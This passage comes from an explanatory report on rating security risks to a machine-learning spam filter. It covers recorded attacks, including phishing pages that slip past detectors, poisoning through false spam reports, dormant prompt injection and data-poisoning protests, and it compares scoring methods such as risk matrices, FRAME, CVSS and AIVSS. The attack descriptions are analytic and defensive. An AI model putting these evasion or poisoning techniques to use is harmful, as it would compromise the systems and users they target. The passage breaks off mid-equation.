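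The Proofpoint case is closer to the email filter. The researchers trained their copy of the spam filter on scores that the product had written into emails. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the attack left other parts of Proofpoint's protection intact. The operators can still guard against a similar attack by keeping their filter's scores out of messages that outsiders can read.

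One case is listed without a reason for doubt. In 2011, Google accused Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of copying Google's search results, which Microsoft denied. Raff and colleagues note that neither side needed machine learning for this. The tax fraud is therefore the only one of the eight cases in which criminals clearly caused harm, and other measures could have stopped them.

This usefully corrects lists of "real-world attacks", but not all six reasons concern realism. The third is about whether a fingerprint check would have prevented the tax fraud, which did happen and cost a great deal of money. The sixth shows only that nobody has confirmed a criminal use. Raff and colleagues themselves say that an attacker in such cases would have the means and a motive.

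The selection excluded attacks that relied on human effort. This removed Tay, the clearest poisoning case, and would also remove a spammer who rewords messages by hand. The classification is therefore better evidence of the risk from automated attacks than of the risk from manual ones.

None of the eight cases is malicious poisoning. A summary table in the paper lists the hat and the leaked face recognition data as poisoning, but the hat alters an input to a finished model, and the leak only made later attacks possible. Raff and colleagues searched specifically for poisoning by attackers with limited knowledge of the model and found none. They also report that a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks identified none that had happened in real life. People have, however, tried to poison Gmail's spam filter.

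### What phishers do to a deployed detector

If few confirmed attacks resemble those in research papers, attackers may be leaving models alone or using simpler methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found evidence for simpler methods in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They worked with companies on three case studies, one of which produced 100 phishing pages that had got past a detector in use. According to a summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients, the calculation behind most laboratory attacks on images.

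The follow-up study by Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, which shares some of the same researchers, explains how such a detector works. It compares the appearance of a website with the sites of known brands and calculates how closely it resembles each one:

1. If the site is identical to one in the company's collection, the detector treats it as legitimate.
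2. If it closely resembles a brand's site without being identical, the detector treats it as phishing.
3. If it resembles none of them, the detector treats it as a legitimate site of some unknown brand.
4. If the score is in between, the detector lets the page through and puts it in a queue for a person to check.

A phisher wants a page that looks right to a customer but different enough that the detection model doesn't recognize it. Making one doesn't require mathematics. One real phishing page, for example, showed Facebook's name in capitals and in a different font.

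Draganovic and colleagues cite a security company that had more than 9,000 evasions in a single month, meaning phishing pages that its detection missed. ATLAS contains far fewer case studies, but the two figures measure different things. Phishers had deliberately changed some of the missed pages, while the model may simply have misclassified others. The figure also comes without the number of phishing pages the company checked that month, so it can't be converted to a rate.

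The count could also be too low. Analysts for the detector described above check only pages with an in-between score. A phishing page that looks unlike any known brand never enters their queue, so the company would learn of it only if someone complained.

A phishing page that evades a detector does not always cause harm. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had evaded the detector to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised others as phishing. The researchers also thought that most of the pages the company had given them were poorly made. The email filter's operators could likewise give more weight to missed messages that would convince a recipient.

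In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that staff at five companies reported over ten months. Each message had passed every layer of security at the company, which shows that phishing regularly gets past modern protection. Some of those layers may not use machine learning, so the messages do not measure evasion of models alone. The study could include only messages that a recipient noticed.

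Other papers often repeat the finding about gradients without adding new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for instance, cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. A finished phishing page doesn't reveal how its maker designed it, so a few attackers could have used gradients without anyone knowing. But they have little reason to use them while changing a font is enough to evade detection.

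Apruzzese et al. and Raff et al. both suggest that sophisticated attacks on models are rare outside research. They differ on what a team should worry about, because Raff et al. exclude manual attacks, which are the kind a phishing detector faces every day. The phishing evidence is more relevant to the email filter.

### Prompt injection and poisoning as protest

Recent records increasingly concern language models and the agents built on them. Pustozerova and colleagues plot incidents from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and find that a large fraction involve such systems, and that a significant fraction of those are related to security. The new entries in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) are also mainly about agents, including a form of prompt injection that stays inactive until something triggers it.

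Prompt injection is receiving more attention, but none of these sources gives its share of incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues list several AI agent flaws with CVE identifiers, such as EchoLeak and ShareLeak. An identifier shows that someone found a weakness, and that person may well have been a researcher rather than an attacker. They also write that relatively few attacks on AI systems in operation have been documented so far, and that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords.

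Deliberate poisoning has become a form of protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to fill the web with misleading material to make future models less useful. Some artists use Nightshade, a tool that makes images harder for a model to learn from while leaving them looking almost the same to a person.

The article names no commercial model that the protesters have damaged, and it says that AI companies filter their data before training. The laboratory finding that 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor does not show that the protesters can succeed, because a false statement about an ordinary subject, unlike a rare trigger, has to compete with all the accurate pages about it. Protesters may have more effect on models with narrow training data. TechRadar mentions those used by hospitals and banks, which could be harmed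 without being the intended targets.

The movement matters for a risk register mainly because it adds protest as a motive for poisoning data. A team that uses material from the open web therefore cannot dismiss poisoning just because nobody would profit from it.

### What companies keep to themselves

Many attacks never reach a public record because the company has no way to receive reports or does not want to publish them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. These policies tell outside researchers how to report a weakness and whether they can expect a reward. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% of the companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

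The policies that do mention AI differ in what they accept:

| Type of weakness | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |

A company's policy is an imperfect guide to what it does. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy did not mention AI. Other companies may test their models privately and fix the flaws they find without telling anyone.

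Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. The policies focused on technical weaknesses, but discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%. The researchers warn against concluding that technical attacks are rare, because newspapers are more likely to cover an offensive chatbot than a technical flaw, which a company may fix quietly or an attacker may exploit unnoticed.

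*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found the same obstacle in a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024. Failures in internal processes were missing or underrepresented because developers, government bodies and the organisations that used the systems rarely disclosed them. A tampered training set is this kind of failure, since outsiders see only the finished model.

Companies may be more willing to share information in confidence. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, MITRE runs a site where they can confidentially report model tampering and similar attacks. This could help participants recognise attacks that others have suffered, but it does little to help outsiders count them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports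 may not become public either.

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of incidents and vulnerabilities and found that most relied on research papers and news stories. They note that the AI Incident Database does not require enough detail to determine whether other systems have the same weakness.

Attacks on AI agents are harder to document because they can unfold over many steps. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what an incident report should contain, and recommend recording what was in the agent's memory, when it read or changed that memory, which tools it used and what messages it exchanged. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a slow attack might not be discovered until later. Detailed logs can also contain private data and give attackers another target.

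### Why counts are not rates

To turn a number of incidents into a base rate, a team would need to know how many systems could have had one and what share of incidents became public. If N is the number of deployed systems, λ the average number of incidents per system per year, d the share of incidents that someone notices and p the share of noticed incidents that enter the record, then

recorded incidents per year = N × λ × d × p.

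Suppose a database gains ten poisoning incidents in a year. If there are 10,000 exposed systems, people notice half of the incidents, and 2% of the noticed incidents become public, λ is 10/(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.02), or 0.1, which is about one incident per system every ten years. If there are a million systems, people notice 80% of the incidents, and half of those become public, λ is 0.000025, or one incident per system every 40,000 years. These inputs are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones well enough to rule out either result.

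Growth in the number of recorded incidents is also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database added 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to figures from the *AI Index*, an annual report on AI, relayed by the security blog RockCyber. If the number of AI systems in use also grew by 55%, the average system was no more likely to have an incident than before. The increase might also come from greater interest among journalists or more work by volunteers.

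Incident counts can depend more on how reports are collected than on how many incidents occur. In 2025 the OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 incident reports a month, or almost 4,000 a year, according to Anti-Corruption Report. That is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for the year, partly because the OECD figure is for reports and the database's is for incidents.

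The email filter's operators can therefore use the records to find attacks worth testing, but they should not enter any of these counts as a likelihood. The lack of confirmed poisoning cases does not justify entering zero either. If 500 accounts trained the filter to block a shop's receipts, the shop might lose customers without learning why. The operators would see only a small drop in accuracy, and even if they discovered the campaign, they would have little reason to disclose it.

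Label noise is the least likely of the three failures to appear in a public record. One set of criteria used with the AI Incident Database requires someone who suffered harm, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. A wrong label contributes to that behaviour only indirectly. It usually affects a prediction only in combination with thousands of other labels, and a journalist who reports the resulting mistake will probably blame the model. The email filter could train on 12,000 wrong labels a week for years without producing an incident report.

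## Turning likelihood and impact into a score

The email filter's register still lists all three risks as "Not yet scored". The operators need to combine some measurements with a few weak estimates of frequency to decide which risk to deal with first. Most teams do this with a simple grid, though several newer methods use formulas designed for attacks on AI.

### The likelihood-impact matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. A team rates each risk from 1 to 5 on both scales and usually multiplies the two ratings. Many organisations colour the cells, from green for low risks to red for high ones. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that official standards such as US Military Standard 882C encouraged organisations to adopt risk matrices, which are used in fields from terrorism analysis to highway construction.

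The operators might fill in their ratings like this:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 5 | 3 | 15 | Spammers try every day, and some of what gets through is phishing |
| Label noise | 5 | 2 | 10 | Some labels are wrong every week, but most of the harm is annoyance |
| Poisoning | 2 | 4 | 8 | Few practitioners report it, but a campaign could block most of a shop's receipts |

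### Adding how hard the failure is to detect

Failure mode and effects analysis, a method from reliability engineering, adds a third rating. A team lists the ways a product or process can fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection rating means that the team would probably not notice the failure before it did harm. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

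risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

Detection matters a lot for poisoning. In the operators' test, false reports made the filter block 60% of a shop's receipts while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Wrong labels are easier to find, because the operators can have experts check a sample, but somebody has to do that work. The ratings could be:

| Risk | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
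|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Label noise | 4 | 9 | 6 | 216 |

The two risks have the same risk priority number but need different responses. For poisoning, the operators could set an alert for when many new accounts report the same sender. If this lowered the detection rating from 9 to 3, the risk priority number would fall to 72. The alert would do little about label noise, because honest mistakes come from accounts of every age. For label noise, the operators would do better to stop counting all unreported mail as legitimate, or to train the filter to fit the labels less closely.

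Thirteen combinations of ratings produce a score of 216, including 6 × 6 × 6. A rule such as "act on everything above 200" would treat them all the same way.

Small disagreements about a rating can also change the number a lot. If a colleague rates the occurrence of poisoning 4 instead of 3, its number rises by 72, whereas raising the occurrence of label noise from 9 to 10 adds only 24. The occurrence of poisoning is also the rating that the operators know least about.

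### Cox's objections

Ratings like these are ordinal, meaning they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplying the ratings assumes it is twice as bad, which nobody has established.

Suppose the operators decide that each step up the severity scale should represent twice as much harm as the one before. Level 4 then counts as 8, and level 8 counts as 128. The order of severity is unchanged, but poisoning now scores 128 × 3 × 9 = 3,456 and label noise scores 8 × 9 × 6 = 432, so their earlier tie resulted from how the scale was numbered.

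Cox found that a typical matrix of likelihood and impact can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. If a likelihood of 3 means a 10% to 50% chance in a year, and an impact of 3 means 1,000 to 10,000 blocked messages, the expected number of blocked messages in that cell ranges from 100 to 5,000.

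A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means a 1% to 10% chance, and an impact of 4 means 10,000 to 100,000 blocked messages. A risk with a 9% chance of blocking 90,000 messages scores 2 × 4 = 8, and one with an 11% chance of blocking 1,100 scores 3 × 3 = 9. The expected harm is 8,100 messages for the first risk and 121 for the second. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix ranks two hazards involving fuel leaks in the wrong order.

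The problem is worst when the more likely risks are also the less harmful ones. Cox writes that matrices can then be "worse than useless", because they lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A small example shows how this can happen. Put likelihood and impact on scales from 0 to 1, and call a risk "medium" if one of them is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. Now suppose that the two always add up to 0.75:

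- A risk with likelihood 0.65 and impact 0.10 is medium, with an expected harm of 0.065.
- A risk with likelihood 0.375 and impact 0.375 is low, with an expected harm of 0.14.

Every medium risk on this line has an expected harm below 0.125, and every low risk has an expected harm of 0.125 or more. A team that always dealt with medium risks before low ones would therefore always deal with the less harmful risks first. The email filter's risks follow a similar pattern, since label noise is constant and mild while poisoning is rare and serious.

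Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) describes a widespread belief that a risk matrix's ranking reflects an underlying numerical ranking. Whether it does depends partly on how the team colours the cells. The lowest-likelihood column includes chances close to zero, so some risks in it have almost no expected harm, however bad the outcome would be. If any cell in that column is red, the matrix may rank such a risk above a larger one in a green cell. This is a problem for teams that would want to rate a rare but disastrous backdoor red.

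Cox also objects that people have to interpret the scales, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. One of the operators might rate poisoning by the receipts it would block in an average campaign, and another by the worst phishing attack they can imagine. Cox adds that the categories cannot show where to spend money effectively. To decide that, a team also needs to know what each protection costs and how much loss it would prevent.

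### The defenders' reply

Consultants who use risk matrices mostly accept these findings but dispute how much they matter in practice. In their experience, a matrix keeps a workshop on track, helps managers see the biggest risks at a glance and gets people talking about their assumptions, which can be more useful than the rating. They also argue that a mathematical study examines a matrix in isolation, whereas a competent team defines its scales and questions any result that looks wrong.

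They could add that a precise formula does not make up for missing data. The operators' best evidence of how often poisoning happens is two cases among 139 practitioners over an unknown number of years. Entering 1.4% in a formula looks more rigorous than entering "3 out of 10", but both figures rest on the same evidence.

This argument justifies the meeting better than it justifies multiplying the ratings. The operators can have the same discussion and write down a range, such as a 0.5% to 10% chance of a campaign in a year, which shows how unsure they are in a way that a rating of 3 does not. Cox recommends using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, rather than banning them.

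### How FRAME calculates a score

A team without a specialist in adversarial machine learning may have trouble choosing the ratings. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method that ranks attacks using answers to a questionnaire. It covers nearly 80 attacks, including many kinds of poisoning and five kinds of evasion.

The system's owner first chooses one attacker, such as an outsider who can send email, and answers 33 questions with that attacker in mind. Eleven are about how severe different kinds of harm would be, 18 are about conditions that make attacks easier or harder, such as how easily the attacker can change training labels, and four are about the system itself. A language model rewrites the questions to suit the system. The method converts the answers on harm and conditions to numbers between 0 and 1.

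The next step is feasibility. Shapira and colleagues linked each attack to the conditions it depends on, and FRAME multiplies the answers for those conditions:

F = Score(f₁) × Score(f₂) × … × Score(fₘ).

Attacks that depend on more conditions therefore tend to get lower values. If every answer is 0.8, an attack with four conditions gets 0.41 and one with eight gets 0.17. Poisoning generally depends on more conditions than evasion does.

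Because these products can be very small, FRAME takes their logarithms and stretches the results to fill the range from 0 to 1:

rescaled F = (log(F + ε) − min) / (max − min).

Here min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among all the attacks, and ε is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

The success rate comes from published papers. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract attack results from papers in selected journals and conferences since 2010. FRAME searches for results on the same kind of attack and system. If it finds none, it relaxes the criteria step by step and averages the results, giving closer matches more weight. Of the publications, 56% are about computer vision and 21% are about cybersecurity, so an email filter has fewer close matches than an image classifier.

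Multiplying the rescaled feasibility by the success rate gives a likelihood L. FRAME calculates it separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as putting a sticker on a road sign, and combines the two as 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂). It then calculates the impact I from the owner's answers about harm, and the score is

S = 10 × L × I.

Some attacks get a risk score of zero regardless of their other ratings. For example, an attack that relies on seeing the model's output scores gets zero if the attacker can see only the model's decisions.

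A digital attack might have a rescaled feasibility of 0.9, a success rate of 0.6 and two kinds of harm, rated 0.5 and 0.4. The likelihood is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Subtracting each harm rating from 1 gives 0.5 and 0.6, so the impact is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. The score is 10 × 0.54 × 0.7 = 3.78.

FRAME's "likelihood" is the chance that an attempted attack works, adjusted for how easy the attack is to carry out. It does not include how often anyone attempts one, so the operators would still need a base rate of attempts to estimate how many attacks to expect in a year.

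### Checking FRAME's formulas

The impact formula in the paper is missing a "1 −" at the front. As printed, it is

I = (1 − Score(i₁)) × (1 − Score(i₂)) × …

This would make the impact in the example 0.3 and the score 1.62. Worse harm would also lower the score. If the owner raised the two ratings to 0.9 and 0.8, the impact would be 0.02 and the score about 0.1. But Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the harms.

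The published results suggest this is a misprint. In one case study, evasion of an email security system scored 7.48. The likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the impact must have been at least 0.748. FRAME assigns evasion only one kind of harm, so the printed formula would mean the owners rated that harm at about 0.25 or less. But they described the attack as severe, which fits the corrected formula. Anyone who programs the method from the paper should add the missing "1 −".

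The rescaling is a more serious problem, because it makes every score depend on the other attacks in the list. Suppose three attacks have feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. Their logarithms are equally spaced, so the rescaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the owner then makes each attack ten times less feasible, the rescaled values stay the same, apart from the tiny effect of ε, so the scores do not show the improvement.

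Adding an attack can also change the scores of the others. A fourth attack with a feasibility of 0.00005 raises the rescaled value of the attack at 0.05 from 0.5 to 0.75. If the fourth attack has a feasibility of zero, the result depends on ε. The attack at 0.05 gets about 0.82 if ε is one millionth and 0.63 if it is one thousandth.

FRAME's scores can therefore rank attacks on one system, but they are a poor way to compare two systems or to track one over time. The published scores show signs of this. The highest-scoring evasion attack got 7.48 for both the email system and a model that ranks product images, and 5.984 (0.8 × 7.48) for two other e-commerce models. These scores may differ only because the owners rated the harm at 1 for the first two systems and 0.8 for the others. The figures would fit a rescaled feasibility of 1 and a success rate of 0.748 in all four cases, but this is a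 guess because the owners' answers are confidential.

The third problem is in the adjustment for adversarial training, or "retraining" as the paper calls it. FRAME multiplies the old score by the success rate that attacks had against retrained models in published papers:

S′ = S × (success rate after retraining).

But the old score already includes the success rate before retraining, so the formula counts success twice. In the worked example, suppose retraining lowers the success rate from 0.6 to 0.3. The paper's formula gives 3.78 × 0.3 = 1.13. Replacing the old rate with the new one gives 10 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.89. Even if retraining has no effect and the success rate stays at 0.6, the formula lowers the score from 3.78 to 2.27.

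Shapira and colleagues applied the adjustment to a model that scores customers' product reviews, and the top evasion attack's score fell from 5.984 to 1.795. That reduction is correct only if the attack always succeeded before retraining. A score of 5.984 implies an original success rate of at least about 60%, so the corrected score would be between 1.8 and 3.0. The highest-scoring attack that retraining did not affect got 2.849, so evasion could have stayed first instead of dropping to fourth, but only if its original success rate was below about 63%.

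### How Shapira and colleagues validated FRAME

The researchers tried FRAME on six systems from different organisations. People who worked on each system answered the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the most significant. All of them agreed. Three experts in adversarial machine learning also read the description of each system, looked at FRAME's ranking, discussed it and gave a joint rating of its accuracy out of 10:

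| System | Experts' rating | Highest-scoring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | 9 | Evasion, 5.984 |
| Email security | 9 | Evasion, 7.48 |
| Steering of mobile network traffic | 10 | Backdoor poisoning, 7.0 |
| Ranking of product images | 8 | Evasion, 7.48 |
| Control of satellite beams | 10 | Evasion, 7.389 |
| Relevance of products to searches | 8 | Evasion, 5.984 |

The average is 9 out of 10. Because the experts rated each system together, there are six ratings, not eighteen.

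The experts also saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it. People who are shown a plausible list can easily find reasons for its order and have trouble noticing what is missing. A better test would have the experts rank the attacks without seeing FRAME's output, then compare the lists. The owners' agreement is even weaker evidence, because FRAME's scores depend on their answers about which harms were worst.

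The experts rated the relevance of one privacy attack on the search model at only 2 out of 10, though FRAME had also given that attack a low score. They suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may catch an attacker who sends many.

Even a perfect match with expert opinion would not show that FRAME predicts attacks. Both the ranking and the expert opinion could be based on assumptions from the same research papers, and those assumptions could be wrong about what criminals do. To test FRAME's predictions, someone would have to score many systems and later check whether the attacks with high scores occurred more often or did more harm. A quicker but partial test would be to attack the systems and see whether the estimated success rates were about right.

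Those estimates also depend on how accurately the language model extracted information from the papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. That score covers everything in a record, so it does not measure how many of the success rates were wrong. The published rates may also be too low or too high for a real system.

The email security case is closest to the running example. The attacker is an outsider who sends messages and sees which ones arrive. The five highest-scoring attacks were three kinds of evasion, with scores of 7.48, 6.867 and 6.481, and two attacks on privacy. Poisoning was not among them, although according to the description of one attack, the system might retrain on the attacker's emails. In four of the other systems, at least one kind of poisoning reached the top five, so the method can rank it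 highly.

The filter's operators should run FRAME at least twice, once for a spammer and once for a competitor who has hundreds of accounts and can also supply labels. They cannot use FRAME for label noise because the list contains only attacks.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader method that scores 29 groups of AI failures, drawing on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. It multiplies likelihood by impact, adjusts the result for factors such as regulation and the setting in which the system operates, and runs simulations to show how much the score could vary. The resulting range is more informative than a single number, but incident counts cannot supply the likelihoods, and if those are guessed, the range depends on the guesses.

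### What CVSS measures

Security teams already have a standard way to rate software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst records how an attacker can reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do anything. The analyst also rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns these ratings into a base score from 0 to 10, which measures the flaw's severity but doesn't account for how often attackers exploit it.

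The Proofpoint weakness exposed the spam filter's scores in email headers. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*), an attacker with a copy of the model could craft malicious emails that receive better scores. Spain's national cybersecurity institute lists a CVSS base score of 3.7 (low) under version 3 and 4.3 (medium) under version 2 (INCIBE, *CVE-2019-20634*, 2020).

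The score is low because, according to Intruder's *CVE-2019-20634*, the analysts recorded a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. They counted the leak of information about the model but not the malicious email that the leak could help deliver. This is defensible, because the leak is the direct effect of the flaw, but someone who runs an email filter cares mainly about the malicious email. If the analysts had also recorded a low impact on integrity, the version 3.1 formula would have given 4.8, which is medium.

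*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests whether CVSS and three other general scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. The researchers collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including evasion and poisoning. Three AI systems scored every attack, and the researchers averaged the scores and reviewed the reasoning behind them. The scores varied little from one attack to another. The researchers conclude that many of the factors in these scoring systems, especially the narrowly defined ones in CVSS, fit such attacks poorly.

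That may be true, but the AI scorers could have caused some of the uniformity, because averaging three ratings and rounding the result pulls scores towards the middle. To check the scorers, the researchers had them rate nine known software flaws. The scorers reproduced the official CVSS ratings exactly for seven of the nine, but matched completely on only one for SSVC, a less widely used system that sorts flaws by how urgently an organisation should act. The nine flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the AI systems may have reproduced published CVSS ratings from their training data, which they could not do for newly described attacks.

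### What AIVSS adds

OWASP publishes a scoring system for AI agents, which plan and act with some independence. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March. The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score B and raises it according to what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − B) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

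AIVSS = (B + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The factor sum adds the scores for ten features, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and self-modification, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection, though OWASP describes the 0.67 limit as provisional.

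In one of its worked examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database from which a public relations AI agent retrieves information. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factor sum is 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06, which raises the score to 8.9. When a flaw scores much higher than its CVSS base, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by limiting its memory or tools, because fixing the flaw alone will not reduce the risk much.

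This leaves the agent's model unchanged, unlike the kind of data poisoning the email filter faces. OWASP's ten core risks include manipulation of an agent's memory and a compromised supply chain, but there is no separate category for tampering with training data or for label noise.

The operators could still try to score their poisoning risk. An attacker can reach the filter over the internet with an ordinary account and needs no action from a user. If the operators also consider the attack simple and the harm to integrity low, their ratings match those of another OWASP example, which has a CVSS score of 5.3. The filter sorts mail without a person's approval and keeps what it has learned from week to week, so they might give it 1 each for autonomy and memory. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the AIVSS score would be 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.2 × 0.97, or about 6.2, which is medium, like the CVSS score.

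This calculation leaves out much of what the operators know. The score would be the same whether the attacker needed five accounts or 500, and whether the filter blocked 6% or 60% of the receipts, as long as the analyst called the harm "low". It also leaves out the chance that anyone will attempt the attack.

Neither CVSS nor AIVSS can rate label noise. A CVSS score depends on how an attacker would reach the flaw and what privileges they would need, but there is no attacker when an honest customer mistakenly reports a newsletter as spam. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, so it has the same limitation.

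OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, and advises teams not to average them and to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent. This is sensible, but the formula itself adds and multiplies ratings that have no common unit, a practice that critics of risk priority numbers object to. The worked examples also show the compression that Cox found in matrices. The ten CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven of the AIVSS scores are critical and three are high, so the bands offer little help in choosing which to deal with first.

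### Entering the ratings in the register

For their own register, the operators can use the three scales from failure mode and effects analysis, which work for failures with or without an attacker. They keep the separate ratings beside each product and note which one is the least certain:

| | Evasion | Poisoning | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Occurrence | 10 | 3 | 9 |
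| Detection | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Product | 240 | 216 | 216 |
| Main evidence | 40% of reworked spam got through in tests | 2,000 false reports led the filter to block 60% of a shop's receipts | An estimated 6% of labels are wrong |
| Least certain rating | Severity, because nobody has counted how much of the spam that gets through is phishing | Occurrence, because the survey evidence is two cases | Severity, because nobody has compared the filter with one trained on correct labels |

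Evasion's score of 240 is too close to poisoning's 216 to justify ranking evasion first. Raising poisoning's occurrence rating by one point would increase its score to 288 and reverse the order.

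## Weighing expected loss against the cost of protection

To decide which protections to buy, the email filter's operators have to estimate their losses in the same unit as each protection's price, usually money.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. If a poisoning campaign has a 5% chance of happening in a year and would cost $20,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. For frequent failures, the operators can multiply the number of failures by the cost of each. If the filter makes 50,000 mistakes a month and each costs $1 in complaints and lost time, the expected loss is $50,000 a month.

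Protection is worth buying if it reduces expected loss by more than it costs. Insurers use a similar calculation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes pricing insurance for AI agents by multiplying severity, probability and usage, since an agent that does more work has more chances to fail.

### How much accuracy to give up for robustness

Raff and colleagues use expected loss to decide when a company should replace its normal model with a robust one. A robust model resists attacks better but is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, because it does not use weakly predictive features that are easy to manipulate.

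Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of all predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. If every attack on the normal model succeeds, its expected loss per prediction is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp.

The robust model is wrong at the rate 1 − A + z on all inputs, including attacks, so its expected loss is

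cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

The two are equal when

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z.

The left side is the saving on attacks, and the right side is the cost of the extra ordinary errors. If r = cₐ/cₙ, the largest accuracy loss worth accepting is

z = rpA / ((1 − p) + rp).

For the email filter, A is 0.95. If 1% of its messages are attacks, the limits are:

| Cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error (r) | Largest acceptable accuracy loss | Lowest acceptable accuracy |
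|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 points | 94.05% |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 86.3% |
| 100 | 47.7 points | 47.3% |

The cost ratio matters a great deal. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay it, or a court may order them to, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. The last row is absurd as advice because the filter would be wrong more than half the time. Users would leave long before that, so the cost of an ordinary error would not stay constant.

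The published break-even equation is missing a z after cₙ. As printed, it has no solution when r = 1 and p = 0.01, because it reduces to 1 = 0.0095. The paper's result for equal costs, z = Ap, is still correct.

### Including the cost of building the robust model

Suppose every error costs $1, and a robust filter would be 94.5% accurate, compared with 95% for the normal filter. In a month with 10,000 attacks and 990,000 ordinary messages, the normal filter misclassifies 49,500 ordinary messages and lets all 10,000 attacks through, which costs $59,500. The robust filter misclassifies 5.5% of the million messages, which costs $55,000. The robust filter would therefore save $4,500 a month, so it is worth using only if it costs less than that to build and run.

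The filter is retrained every week, so $4,500 a month allows about $1,040 of extra cost per retraining. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a conventional model costs $40 to $100,000 and write that a robust one can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Even at the bottom of both ranges, each retraining would cost $4,000, which is over the limit. Cheaper methods include making altered copies of some training messages once and adding them to the training set.

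The paper's equation for this step has another misprint, a minus sign where there should be a plus. As printed, the equation gives a saving of $5,600 instead of $4,500.

### Using measured success rates

The calculation so far assumes that every attack on the normal filter succeeds, but in the operators' own test only 43% of reworked spam got through. If s₀ and s₁ are the shares of attacks that get past the normal and robust models, the saving per prediction is

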